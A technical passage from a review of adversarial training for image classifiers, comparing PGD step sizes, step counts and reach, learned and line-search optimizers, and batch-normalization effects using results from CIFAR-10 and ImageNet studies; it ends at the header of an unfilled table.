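A ten-step attack that starts from the clean input can reach the largest budget only if the step size is at least 0.03. As expected, PGD overtakes FGSM between step sizes of 0.02 and 0.05. Doubling the step size from 0.05 to 0.10 makes hardly any difference, because the attack can already reach every budget at 0.05. The figures come from single runs, but the index falls with every increase in step size.

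Rajhans and Khawarev explain the pattern differently, but they make an arithmetic error. They take ten steps of 0.01 to add up to 0.30, and conclude that PGD regains its full strength at the largest budget. The steps add up to 0.10, a third of that budget. They also argue that clipping prevents PGD from reaching the limit at a budget of 0.033. But if the gradient keeps pushing a feature in one direction, the feature reaches 0.033 on the fourth step, and clipping then holds it there. Short steps should therefore weaken PGD least at small budgets and most at large ones, the reverse of what Rajhans and Khawarev describe.

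With steps of 0.01, no feature can move by more than 0.10 from its clean value, so clipping has no effect at budgets of 0.10 or more. PGD therefore produces the same perturbation at seven of the ten budgets in the test, and accuracy cannot fall any further. The step size alone would flatten the curve in this way, but an evaluator might suspect gradient masking, because Athalye and colleagues list a budget that makes no difference among their warning signs.

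The arithmetic behind this problem is the same in any units, although Rajhans and Khawarev consider the problem specific to tabular data with normalized features. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* used the same ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 as its training attack. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting each step size to the feature's budget divided by the number of steps. This works from a clean start but leaves no slack. If a feature's gradient points the other way for one of ten steps, the feature ends at 80% of the budget.

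### Steps that are too long

A step of 2ε moves a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to a limit or past it. After clipping, every pixel with a non-zero gradient is at −ε or ε, so the attack can change direction between steps but can only land on corners of the allowed set.

Steps of length ε, as in the two-step attack, have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a pixel starts at −3 and the gradient pushes it up and then down. With steps of 8, the pixel goes to 5 and back to −3, so the steps cancel. A pixel that starts at 3 is clipped to 8 instead of reaching 11, and then returns to 0. In the seven-step attack, a single reversal moves a pixel only from 8 to 6, and the next gradient may push it back up.

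Projection hides part of this overshoot. If the gradient always pushes a pixel upwards, two steps of 8 and two steps of 16 both leave it at 8. The results differ only when the direction changes. From the upper limit, a step of 8 leads back to 0 and a step of 16 leads to −8. Because projection keeps the perturbation within the budget, one cannot tell from its final size that the steps were too long. One can instead compare the loss after each step. If it repeatedly falls and rises, the steps are probably too long for the loss surface.

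Long evaluation attacks generally do best with fairly short steps. For their 150-step PGD attack, Croce and Hein tried step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on several networks and found that ε/10 worked best on average. In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, they compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy among these fixed-step versions. The 2017 training attack also uses steps of ε/4 (2 at a budget of 8).

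The exceptions mostly involved gradient masking. Steps of 2ε tended to work best on networks with misleading gradients, perhaps because a long step can take the attack out of a region where the gradient points the wrong way. Longer steps also helped against the defence with rescaled logits. Increasing the step size from ε/10 to ε/2 cut its accuracy from 12.9% to 2.5%, although 150 steps of ε/10 could already cross the allowed set several times. The steps must therefore be long enough in total to cross the allowed set, but above that minimum the best step size depends on the network and the number of steps.

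In Croce and Hein's longest runs, none of the seven fixed step sizes they tried, between ε/100 and 2ε, solved the inner maximization well. Over 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the loss levelled off below what Auto-PGD found. Auto-PGD adapts its step size, but it relies on many steps to judge its progress. In a seven-step run, its first checkpoints would fall after steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, so from the second checkpoint on it would be judging progress from one step at a time.

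### Choosing the step during training

A classic way to choose a step size is backtracking line search. It tries a long step first and halves it until the loss rises by enough. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, added it to ten-step PGD and accepted a step α when

$$L(x'+\alpha p)\;\ge\; L(x')+c\,\alpha\,\|p\|_2^2$$

where p is the gradient at the current point x′ and c is 0.0001. A short enough step along the gradient of a smooth loss always passes this test. On MNIST, training with line search raised robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% when the evaluation attack used line search too.

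The baseline in this experiment may have been weak. In the paper's main MNIST experiment, ordinary PGD training reached 94.89% under a ten-step attack, so line search may have made up for a poorly chosen fixed step. Xiong and Hsieh use the experiment only as motivation. Every candidate step needs another forward pass, and they consider line search impractical for training.

Their main proposal replaces the PGD step with a learned one. A small recurrent network, with only 120 parameters, receives the gradient for one pixel together with a memory of earlier steps and outputs that pixel's next change. The same 120 parameters serve every pixel, but each pixel has its own memory, so two pixels can move by different amounts. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks usually have, because these would keep moving a pixel even after its gradient had reached zero. They train this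 optimizer alongside the classifier to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} t\,L(\theta,x'_t,y)$$

where x′ₜ is the image after step t. The weights make the final loss count most, while the earlier terms reward an attack that raises the loss quickly.

The learned optimizer is a strong attack for the number of steps it takes. On a 16-layer VGG network trained with ordinary PGD, ten steps of the learned optimizer left 41.07% accuracy, compared with 42.32% for ten PGD steps and 40.75% for 100 PGD steps. Xiong and Hsieh also combined the optimizer with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps the loss on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output.

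Yang and colleagues changed the PGD step in another way, by dropping the sign function. Ordinary PGD moves a pixel with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient. Simply using the raw gradient made the attack weaker, because clipping after each step discards most of the information about size. Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), therefore keeps an unclipped perturbation δ in the background and clips only the copy at which it computes the gradient:

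$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^t+\alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(\theta,\;x+\mathrm{clip}(\delta^t,-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\;y\big)$$

At the end, RGD clips δ once more. If the hidden value for a pixel has risen to 20 and the limit is 8, the pixel's perturbation stays at 8 until later gradients lower the hidden value by more than 12. A strong early gradient can outweigh several weak ones in the opposite direction, whereas ordinary PGD would count each equally. RGD needs no more forward and backward passes than PGD, but its step size still has to be set by hand.

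The following table gives robust accuracy after training with ordinary PGD and with each alternative. "CW" stands for the loss function from Carlini and Wagner.

| Change to the training attack | Data and network | Evaluation attack | Ordinary PGD | Changed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | MNIST | PGD | 87.33% | 88.71% |
| Learned optimizer | CIFAR-10, VGG | PGD-100 | 40.75% | 42.89% |
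| Learned optimizer | CIFAR-10, wide | PGD-100 | 45.13% | 45.98% |
| Learned optimizer, TRADES | CIFAR-10, wide | PGD-100 | 52.68% | 55.68% |
| Learned optimizer, TRADES | CIFAR-10, wide | CW, 100 steps | 53.68% | 54.11% |
| RGD, 5 steps | CIFAR-10, wide | PGD-10 | 37.86% | 52.15% |
| RGD, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, wide | PGD-10 | 48.33% | 52.19% |

The learned optimizer brings a consistent but small improvement. Xiong and Hsieh trained each network five times and reported the lowest accuracy, so a lucky run is less likely to explain the improvement. To check for gradient masking, they also attacked the VGG networks with perturbations computed on other networks, and the networks trained with the learned optimizer were still the most accurate. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the evaluation attack. With TRADES on the wide network, the gain was 3.00 points under PGD-100 and 0.43 points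 under the Carlini-Wagner loss, while clean accuracy fell by 1.68 points. Xiong and Hsieh give no AutoAttack results, but the smaller gain is probably the better estimate of the gain under AutoAttack, because AutoAttack also varies the loss function.

Their method also roughly doubles the training time per epoch. In the same time, ordinary PGD training could take about 21 steps instead of ten, but they do not report how well that would have worked.

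The much larger gains from RGD probably come more from a weak PGD baseline than from a stronger attack. Against an already trained network, seven steps of RGD left 42.88% accuracy and seven steps of tuned PGD left 43.19%. This 0.3-point advantage seems far too small to explain the 14-point gain that Yang and colleagues report after five-step training. Their PGD baseline, a wide network trained with five steps, had 37.86% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, while Wang and Zhang's network, trained with only two steps, had 46.7% under 20. A step size too short for five steps could explain the weak baseline, as could other differences in training. With ten training steps, the gain on the wide network shrank to 3.86 points, and on a plain convolutional network it was 1.68.

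Yang and colleagues tested these trained networks only with ten-step PGD, so the results could also reflect gradient masking. They also combined RGD with part of AutoAttack, but only to evaluate other researchers' networks. Replacing the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points, which again suggests that the sign function weakens a well-tuned attack very little.

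LAS-AT, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the attack strategy during training, including the number of steps and the step size. Yang and colleagues evaluated a wide residual network from that work on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At a budget of 16, it had 11.56% robust accuracy under 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The evaluation has no matching network trained with fixed settings, so the figure does not show how much robustness the learned settings added.

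## From one to sixteen steps on CIFAR-10

Wang and Zhang compared only two training attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained networks with six step counts between 1 and 16 and tested them all with the same strong attack. Robust accuracy rose with every increase in steps, but going from ten to sixteen added only about half a point. The step size changed along with the number of steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of extra steps.

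### The sweep

The network was WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights. Each training attack started at a random point within a budget of 8. Gowal and colleagues ran the sweep once with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and once with 500,000 images added from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. The added images had no labels, so an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 supplied the labels.

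They trained two networks for each setting. During training they measured accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images and kept each network's best checkpoint, then reported test results for the better of the two. For the ten-step attack, their default, they trained ten networks and reported the spread.

The evaluation attack ran Auto-PGD with two loss functions, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. It then ran MultiTargeted, which pushes each image towards every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts. On a published model, this combination gave 53.38% robust accuracy and AutoAttack gave 53.42%, so the figures below are comparable with AutoAttack results.

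| Steps | Step size | Reach | Passes per batch | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
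| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% |

Passes are forward-backward pairs, counted as K + 1. Once the attack has at least two steps, clean accuracy tends to fall as robust accuracy rises. With the extra images, clean accuracy falls at every increase in steps, from 92.34% to 90.73%, while robust accuracy rises by nearly five points. Without them, the decline is less regular, but clean accuracy also varies more between networks. Across the ten networks trained with the ten-step attack, the spread was 1.20 points for clean accuracy and 0.23 for robust accuracy. With the extra images, it was 0.25 points for both.

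### The return on each increase

| Change in steps | Passes multiplied by | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.50 | 14.27 | 12.14 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 2.44 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 10 to 16 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

(The text of the paper gives 2.59 points for the change from four to eight steps, but the accuracies in its table differ by 2.14.)

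The large gain from the second step probably reflects a collapse in one-step training. The one-step attack used the same random start and step size of 10 as Wong and colleagues, whose best network kept 83.81% clean accuracy. The one-step network here reached only 70.31%, much closer to the 71% clean accuracy they got when training collapsed and early stopping rescued the network. Training here lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. In other long runs, one-step training with a random start collapsed at around epoch 70. If the same happened here, the best checkpoint came from before the first drop in the learning rate, when the network was still far from fully trained.

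One-step training can do better than that. RobustBench lists the one-step network of Wong and colleagues at 43.21% under AutoAttack, although it is smaller than WRN-28-10. Compared with that result, the second step adds four or five points rather than fourteen. But WRN-28-10 does seem hard to train with a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 35.77% under AutoAttack over three seeds for this network after one-step training with a random start. N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and no clipping, gave 41.65%.

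Going from ten to sixteen steps gains only 0.51 points, about twice the spread of the ten-step runs, which is small enough that chance is a concern. The sixteen-step figure also comes from the better of two networks, while the ten-step figure appears to be an average, and this difference could account for about 0.1 points. The gain is nearly the same size with the extra images, which makes a small real effect more likely. Still, a single pair of runs could easily fail to show it. For a smaller network trained with PGD-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95 ± 0.54% under AutoAttack, a spread larger than the whole gain.

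Gowal and colleagues interpret the half-point difference in two conflicting ways, both defensible. In a footnote they write that more steps brought no significant improvement, but in the appendix they conclude that stronger inner optimization improves robustness.

### More steps or more reach

The sweep used the step size

$$\alpha=\max\left(\frac{1.25\,\varepsilon}{K},\;0.007\right)$$

on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For one, two and four steps the first term is larger, and the reach stays at 1.25ε, or 10 levels. From eight steps on, the second term takes over. It fixes the step at about 1.8 levels, so every further step adds reach. (The paper elsewhere gives the step size of the ten-step attack as 2 levels. If the longer attacks all used that value, their reaches were 16, 20 and 32.)

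With a random start and a constant push, a reach of 10 leaves 37.5% of pixels short of the limit. A reach of 14.3, the exact reach of the eight-step attack, leaves 11% short, and a reach of 18 leaves none. So going from four to eight steps improved the attack both by computing the gradient twice as often and by letting it carry more pixels to the edge of the allowed set.

The gains follow increases in reach fairly closely. Doubling the steps from two to four, with the reach unchanged, added almost nothing without the extra images. Going from four to eight steps, with more reach, added two points. More reach alone can add this much, as it did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step runs. It may also explain why Wang and Zhang's two large steps did nearly as well as seven small ones.

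With the extra images, going from two to four steps at a constant reach added 1.56 points, several times the spread of the ten-step runs. Extra gradients therefore probably help even when the reach stays the same. The experiments don't include a four-step attack with steps of 4 or more. If that attack came close to the eight-step result, training could get most of the gain between four and eight steps with five passes per batch instead of nine.

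The distance an attack can move a pixel explains much less of the change from ten steps to sixteen. Both attacks can move a pixel across the whole allowed range, so extra distance helps only pixels whose gradient changes sign along the way. The last half point more likely comes from finer correction of the perturbation, or from chance.

### Other uses of the same compute

The same paper varied many other parts of training, always with the ten-step attack and nearly always with the same network. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy over the default.

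| Change | Added training compute | Gain | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 1.55 times the passes | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | none | 0.88 | – |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | very little | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Averaged weights | very little | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| TRADES loss | one or two passes | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Training budget of 9.6 instead of 8 | none | 1.01 | 0.36 |
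| WRN-34-20, a larger network | about 5 times | 2.11 | 2.49 |
| 500,000 extra images | about twice | 7.61 | – |

SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Averaged weights are a running average of the network's weights during training, used in place of the final weights.

Several changes that added almost no computation helped more than the six extra steps did. The gain from a batch size of 512 may be luck, because batches of 256 and 1,024 gave 50.74% and 50.60%, slightly below the default. A real benefit at 512 alone would be odd, and the best of four similar settings will often look good by chance. The evidence for averaged weights is stronger. The five slowest averaging rates all beat the default by more than half a point without the extra images, although the slowest one hurt when those images were included.

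Among changes that do add compute, extra attack steps do not stand out as a poor use of it, though the figures below are rough. Going from ten to sixteen steps added 0.51 points for 1.55 times the passes, or about 0.8 points per doubling. WRN-34-20 has 186 million weights instead of 36 million. If compute grows in proportion to the weights, the larger network added about 0.9 points per doubling, or 1.05 with the extra images. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 added 0.91 points, but doubling the time again lost 0.64 because the network overfitted. Extra steps slow only training, whereas a larger network is also slower to use.

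Extra images were far more productive than any of these. Training with them doubled the total number of images processed and raised robust accuracy by 7.61 points.

Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, averaged weights, SiLU and a larger share of extra images in each batch. The same WRN-28-10 reached 62.76%, compared with 58.41% for the default setup with extra images. A network with 267 million weights reached 65.87%. Neither result depended on a longer training attack.

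### How linear the loss becomes

Gowal and Qin had both worked on an earlier study that helps explain why the returns fall. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, also trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction. Their measure is

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

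The last two terms subtract the loss predicted at x + δ using the loss and gradient at the clean image. γ is the largest error of that prediction in the allowed set, and it is zero if the loss is exactly linear there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment compares the directions of gradients at two points, while γ compares loss values and so also measures how much error a misleading gradient causes in the predicted loss.

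Finding the maximum is itself an attack problem, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD. They tracked the result on training images throughout training.

| Training steps | γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the 2020 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 33.48% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 47.75% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 47.91% |
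| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 50.05% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 51.31% |

The values of γ are orders of magnitude. The robust accuracies of the 2019 networks are for MultiTargeted with 200 steps and 20 restarts.

A loss of 10 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00005. With γ near 10, the gradient at the clean image can predict almost no increase in loss even when some perturbation would reduce the correct label's probability to almost zero. The probability predicted from the gradient is off by a factor of at most about 1.1 when γ is near 0.1.

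The definition also limits how much extra steps can find. FGSM maximizes the linear prediction exactly, and the true loss at the FGSM point is at most γ below that prediction. At every other allowed point, the true loss is at most γ above the same maximum. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;-\;L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\;\le\;2\gamma$$

On a network with γ of 0.1, no attack of any length can raise the loss by more than 0.2 above what a single full step achieves. On a network with γ of 10, the bound is 20, which is too large to be informative. So once a training attack is strong enough to keep the loss nearly linear, a longer attack can raise the loss only slightly more, and the training perturbations hardly change. An increase of 0.2 can still change the prediction on images near the decision boundary, so the bound is consistent with the few points that long evaluation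 attacks usually gain. The bound holds for the true γ of an individual image, which a 50-step search over training images may underestimate.

To check whether linearity itself protects a network, Qin and colleagues added it to the training objective. Their method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), replaces the loss on attacked images with

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

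where δ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails most, and λ and μ are constants. Together with the clean loss, the two quantities bound the loss under any allowed attack, so lowering all three lowers the worst case. The inner search now looks for non-linearity instead of a high loss.

A slightly narrower network trained with only the γ penalty and two steps of this search reached 44.50% robust accuracy under MultiTargeted. With two steps of ordinary adversarial training, the same network reached 0.00%. On ImageNet at a budget of 4, the full method with two steps reached 47.0% after 7 hours of training, while adversarial training with 30 steps reached 39.7% after 36 hours. The ImageNet evaluation covered only 1,000 images, but a gap of seven points is too wide for that to matter much. As with GradAlign, an attack with few steps was enough when a penalty kept the loss surface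 close to linear. With only one step, however, LLR reached just 1.60%.

### Two steps: 0% or 48%

The two sweeps differ most on two-step training, which ended at 0.0% in 2019 and at 47.75% in 2020. Both used the same network and included MultiTargeted in the evaluation, so a weak test does not explain the 2020 success. The 2019 failure was not a single unlucky run either, because Qin and colleagues saw it again with the narrower network in the LLR comparison.

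The selection rule might explain the difference, though clean accuracy suggests otherwise. Gowal and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide a collapse, while the 2019 paper mentions no such rule. But a checkpoint from before a collapse would probably resemble Gowal and colleagues' one-step network, which had 70.31% clean accuracy. Their two-step network had 87.84%, which suggests that it stayed robust well into the phase with lower learning rates. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step networks also avoided collapse at a budget of 8 without early stopping, though on a shorter schedule.

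The step itself is a better explanation. For their main CIFAR-10 networks, Qin and colleagues moved pixels using Adam, with a step size of 0.1, rather than by the sign of the gradient. Adam is an optimizer that divides a running average of past gradients by their typical size, so its first step has the full length for every pixel with a non-zero gradient, whatever the gradient's size. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the sweep used the same attack, that length is 25.5 levels, which carries every such pixel to a limit from any starting point. The random start then no longer affects where the pixel lands. A step of 16 has the same effect, and Wong and colleagues' one-step training collapsed to 0% with it.

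The second step may then correct very little. If a pixel's gradient reverses direction but keeps its size, the two gradients nearly cancel in Adam's running average with the usual constants, and the second step moves the pixel back by only 1.3 levels, from 8 to 6.7. A sign step of 5 would move it to 3. For many pixels, the two-step attack of 2019 would have been little more than FGSM with too large a step. The two papers also differ in other ways, including the training schedule and the 2019 setup's gradual increase of the budget over the first 15 epochs. Nobody has rerun one with the other's attack.

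In the 2019 sweep, Adam's steps of 25.5 levels were long enough for even the first to cross the allowed set, so reach hardly varied between four and sixteen steps. Over that range, robust accuracy rose by 0.23 points, compared with 3.40 points in the 2020 sweep. This difference would be expected if most of the 2020 gain beyond four steps came from reach, although the 2019 results also lack repeat runs.

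### Attack settings of the leading models

The best-performing CIFAR-10 models since then have kept the training attack at ten steps. Later work followed the approach of Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains with TRADES and adds up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach with ten steps of 2 levels from a random start, a reach of 20 levels. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the ten-step attack as common practice and list Peng and colleagues' *Robust Principles* (2023), another leading entry, among the work that uses it.

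| Work | Network | Additional images | Training steps | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | about 500,000, real | 10 | 65.88% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million, synthetic | 10 | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million, synthetic | 10 | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million, synthetic | 10 | 71.59% |
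| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million, synthetic | 10 | 73.71% |

The last of these ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. The second entry adds a post-processing step to the same trained network, so it uses the same training attack. The leaderboard then had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and in July 2026 *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024.

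Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher result outside the leaderboard in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack. They too used ten attack steps with TRADES, and 50 million synthetic images, but they increased the length of training to 10,000 epochs. Robust accuracy rose by nine points from 2020 to this result, while the number of attack steps stayed the same.

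Learned attack settings have not produced comparable progress. The best LAS-AT network on RobustBench, a WRN-70-16 trained without additional images, has 57.61% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, also trained without additional images but with a fixed ten-step attack, has 57.14%.

Research on the leading method also still focuses on data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal, and finds that increasing synthetic images from none to 50 million is still important.

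This does not show that ten is the best number of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the number of weights, the number of training images and the quality of those images. They found that, as compute increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the synthetic images are good. They used this finding to train a network with 79 million weights that beat Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million by almost a point on the same training budget. But every run used to fit the formulas had ten attack steps, so the formulas cannot predict the effect of using six or sixteen.

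Using sixteen steps instead of ten would take substantially more compute at this scale. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of ten-step training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The simple K + 1 count gives eleven times, probably because it ignores that an attack step needs no gradients for the weights and can skip about a third of the computation. Based on their estimate, going from ten to sixteen steps would raise the total compute by a factor of about 1.4. With a fixed compute budget, the network would see about 30% fewer images.

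That would not obviously be a bad trade, despite the uniform choice of ten steps, because other uses of compute now bring small returns too. When Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%, or about 0.8 points per doubling of compute. Going from ten to sixteen steps in the 2020 sweep brought gains at the same rate, but the sweep used a much weaker network, so its gain may not carry over.

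Longer attacks might also help less as networks improve, because against an already robust network, some of the extra steps could produce images that no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because the original class was no longer recognizable. Preliminary results indicated that training attacks can produce such images too.

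## Models trained on weak attacks and tested with strong ones

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' networks lost less than five points of robust accuracy when the training attack had two steps instead of sixteen. On ImageNet, shortening the training attack can lower robust accuracy far more. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) cut the training attack from 30 steps to five. In two training setups, this left the network with almost no robustness, although both five-step networks still classified more than 40% of images correctly under a ten-step attack. In a third setup, the same change lowered robust accuracy by only three points.

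### Thirty steps or five on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained a 152-layer residual network with a budget of 16, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. Their training attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class, starting from the clean image one time in five and from a random point otherwise. The evaluation attack also aimed at random classes and took 2,000 steps of size 1 from a random start.

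They compared several ways of using the attacked images. The simplest was to train on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues had done. The older method was to put each clean image in the batch with its attacked copy and average the two losses. A variant added the logit pairing of Kannan and colleagues, which encourages similar class scores for the two images. The last two rows of the table are for networks that used separate batch normalization for clean and attacked images. All figures are accuracies under the 2,000-step attack.

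| Training images | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | 39.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Clean and attacked | 20.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean and attacked, logit pairing | 23.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Clean and attacked, separate normalization | 38.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Clean and attacked, separate normalization, logit pairing | 35.3% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 32.9% |

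Differences in reach do not explain the failures. The attacks with 30 and 20 steps used a step size of 1, the ten-step attack used 2 and the five-step attack used 4. The three shorter attacks therefore all had a reach of 20 levels, yet robust accuracy in the second row fell from 13.6% with 20 steps to zero with five. Those attacks differed only in how often they recomputed the gradient and how far they moved each time.

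With attacked images alone, going from five attack steps to 30 added only 3.3 points of robust accuracy, took about five times as many forward-backward pairs, and lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 62.3%. A change to batch normalization that required no extra computation helped almost as much. Batch normalization normally uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training and stored averages afterward. When Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, the ten-step network reached 39.2% robust accuracy, the same as the 30-step network without the switch.

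They call the loss from shorter attacks marginal for the setups that withstand strong attacks. That fits the first and last rows, but the network with separate normalization and no logit pairing lost 7.1 points.

The same experiments help explain why logit pairing had looked better than it was. Kannan and colleagues had trained their network with a ten-step attack, and Engstrom and colleagues (2018) later found that it had 0% accuracy under a stronger one. Xie and Yuille started from the original settings and changed them one at a time. As long as the training attack had ten steps, changes to the optimizer, learning rate, network and number of graphics cards left accuracy under the 2,000-step attack between 0.7% and 3.3%. Training with 30 steps raised it to 23.0%. A ten-step evaluation attack showed almost none of this gain, with accuracy rising only from 47.3% to 48.8%.

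The absolute figures overstate robustness, because an attack towards a random class is fairly easy to resist. An image of one dog breed may be easy to turn into another breed but hard to turn into an airliner. The best 30-step network in the table is probably the one that Wang and Zhang used for comparison, since the accuracies match. That network had only about 7% accuracy against a 100-step attack that could aim for any wrong class. The comparison between setups is still informative, because all of them faced the same test.

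### Batch normalization with clean and attacked images

Xie and Yuille attribute the failures to batch normalization. They suggest that clean and attacked images behave like data from two different sources. Inside their network, attacked images produced values with a larger mean and variance than clean ones. If a batch contains both, batch normalization computes a single mean and variance for the mixture, and these fit neither kind of image well.

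They tested this by giving the network separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images and sharing all other weights. With 30 attack steps in training, robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.3%, nearly as high as after training on attacked images alone. With five steps, it rose from 0.0% to 31.2%. Group normalization, which cannot mix clean and attacked images because it computes its statistics separately for each image, gave 39.0% with 30 steps.

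These interventions are good evidence that shared statistics contribute to the failure. They also show that clean images in the training data do little harm by themselves. But with two sets of layers, one set must be chosen for each new image without knowing whether the image has been attacked. The network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly with the layers for clean images, and 64.4% with the layers for attacked images, which provide the robustness. Group normalization avoids this choice and had a clean accuracy of 67.5%.

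One result fits the account less well. If the mixture is the problem, robust accuracy should rise steadily as clean images are removed. It instead fell from 20.9% with all the clean images to 20.3% with 80% of them and 15.3% with 60%, then rose to 29.1%, 32.1% and 39.2% as the rest were removed. These appear to be single runs, so part of the dip may be chance.

The account also does not explain why the number of attack steps matters so much. Poor statistics could make any network less robust, but the network trained on mixed batches lost all robustness when the training attack had five steps and kept some when it had 30. The network may have learned to process clean images differently from images produced by a short attack. Half of its training loss rewarded clean accuracy, and it reached 78.6% on clean images, almost the 78.9% of a normally trained network. It could do this by responding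 robustly only to perturbations that resembled those of the five-step attack. A longer attack would then find perturbations that did not trigger this response. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

Xie and Yuille report that with a budget of 8, networks with ordinary batch normalization stayed robust to strong attacks even when their training batches mixed clean and adversarial images. They reason that a smaller budget makes the two kinds of image more alike. However, a smaller budget also makes the loss closer to linear within the allowed set, so a short attack comes closer to the true maximum. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

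### How a network can fit a short attack

Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training is the extreme case of the same problem. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also observed it with a one-step attack other than FGSM. The same thing can happen with several steps, because the attack's result still depends on the network's weights. Training can therefore reach the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, where the attack ends at a harmless point. More steps make this harder, because the gradient must be misleading at several points in a row.

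An evaluator cannot tell such a network from a robust one by its accuracy under the training attack, since the attack fails on both. Testing on new images does not help, because the distorted loss surface can extend to those images and make the training attack fail on them too. The evaluator has to use a different attack. The next table gives Xie and Yuille's results for evaluation attacks of increasing length.

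| Training images and steps | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
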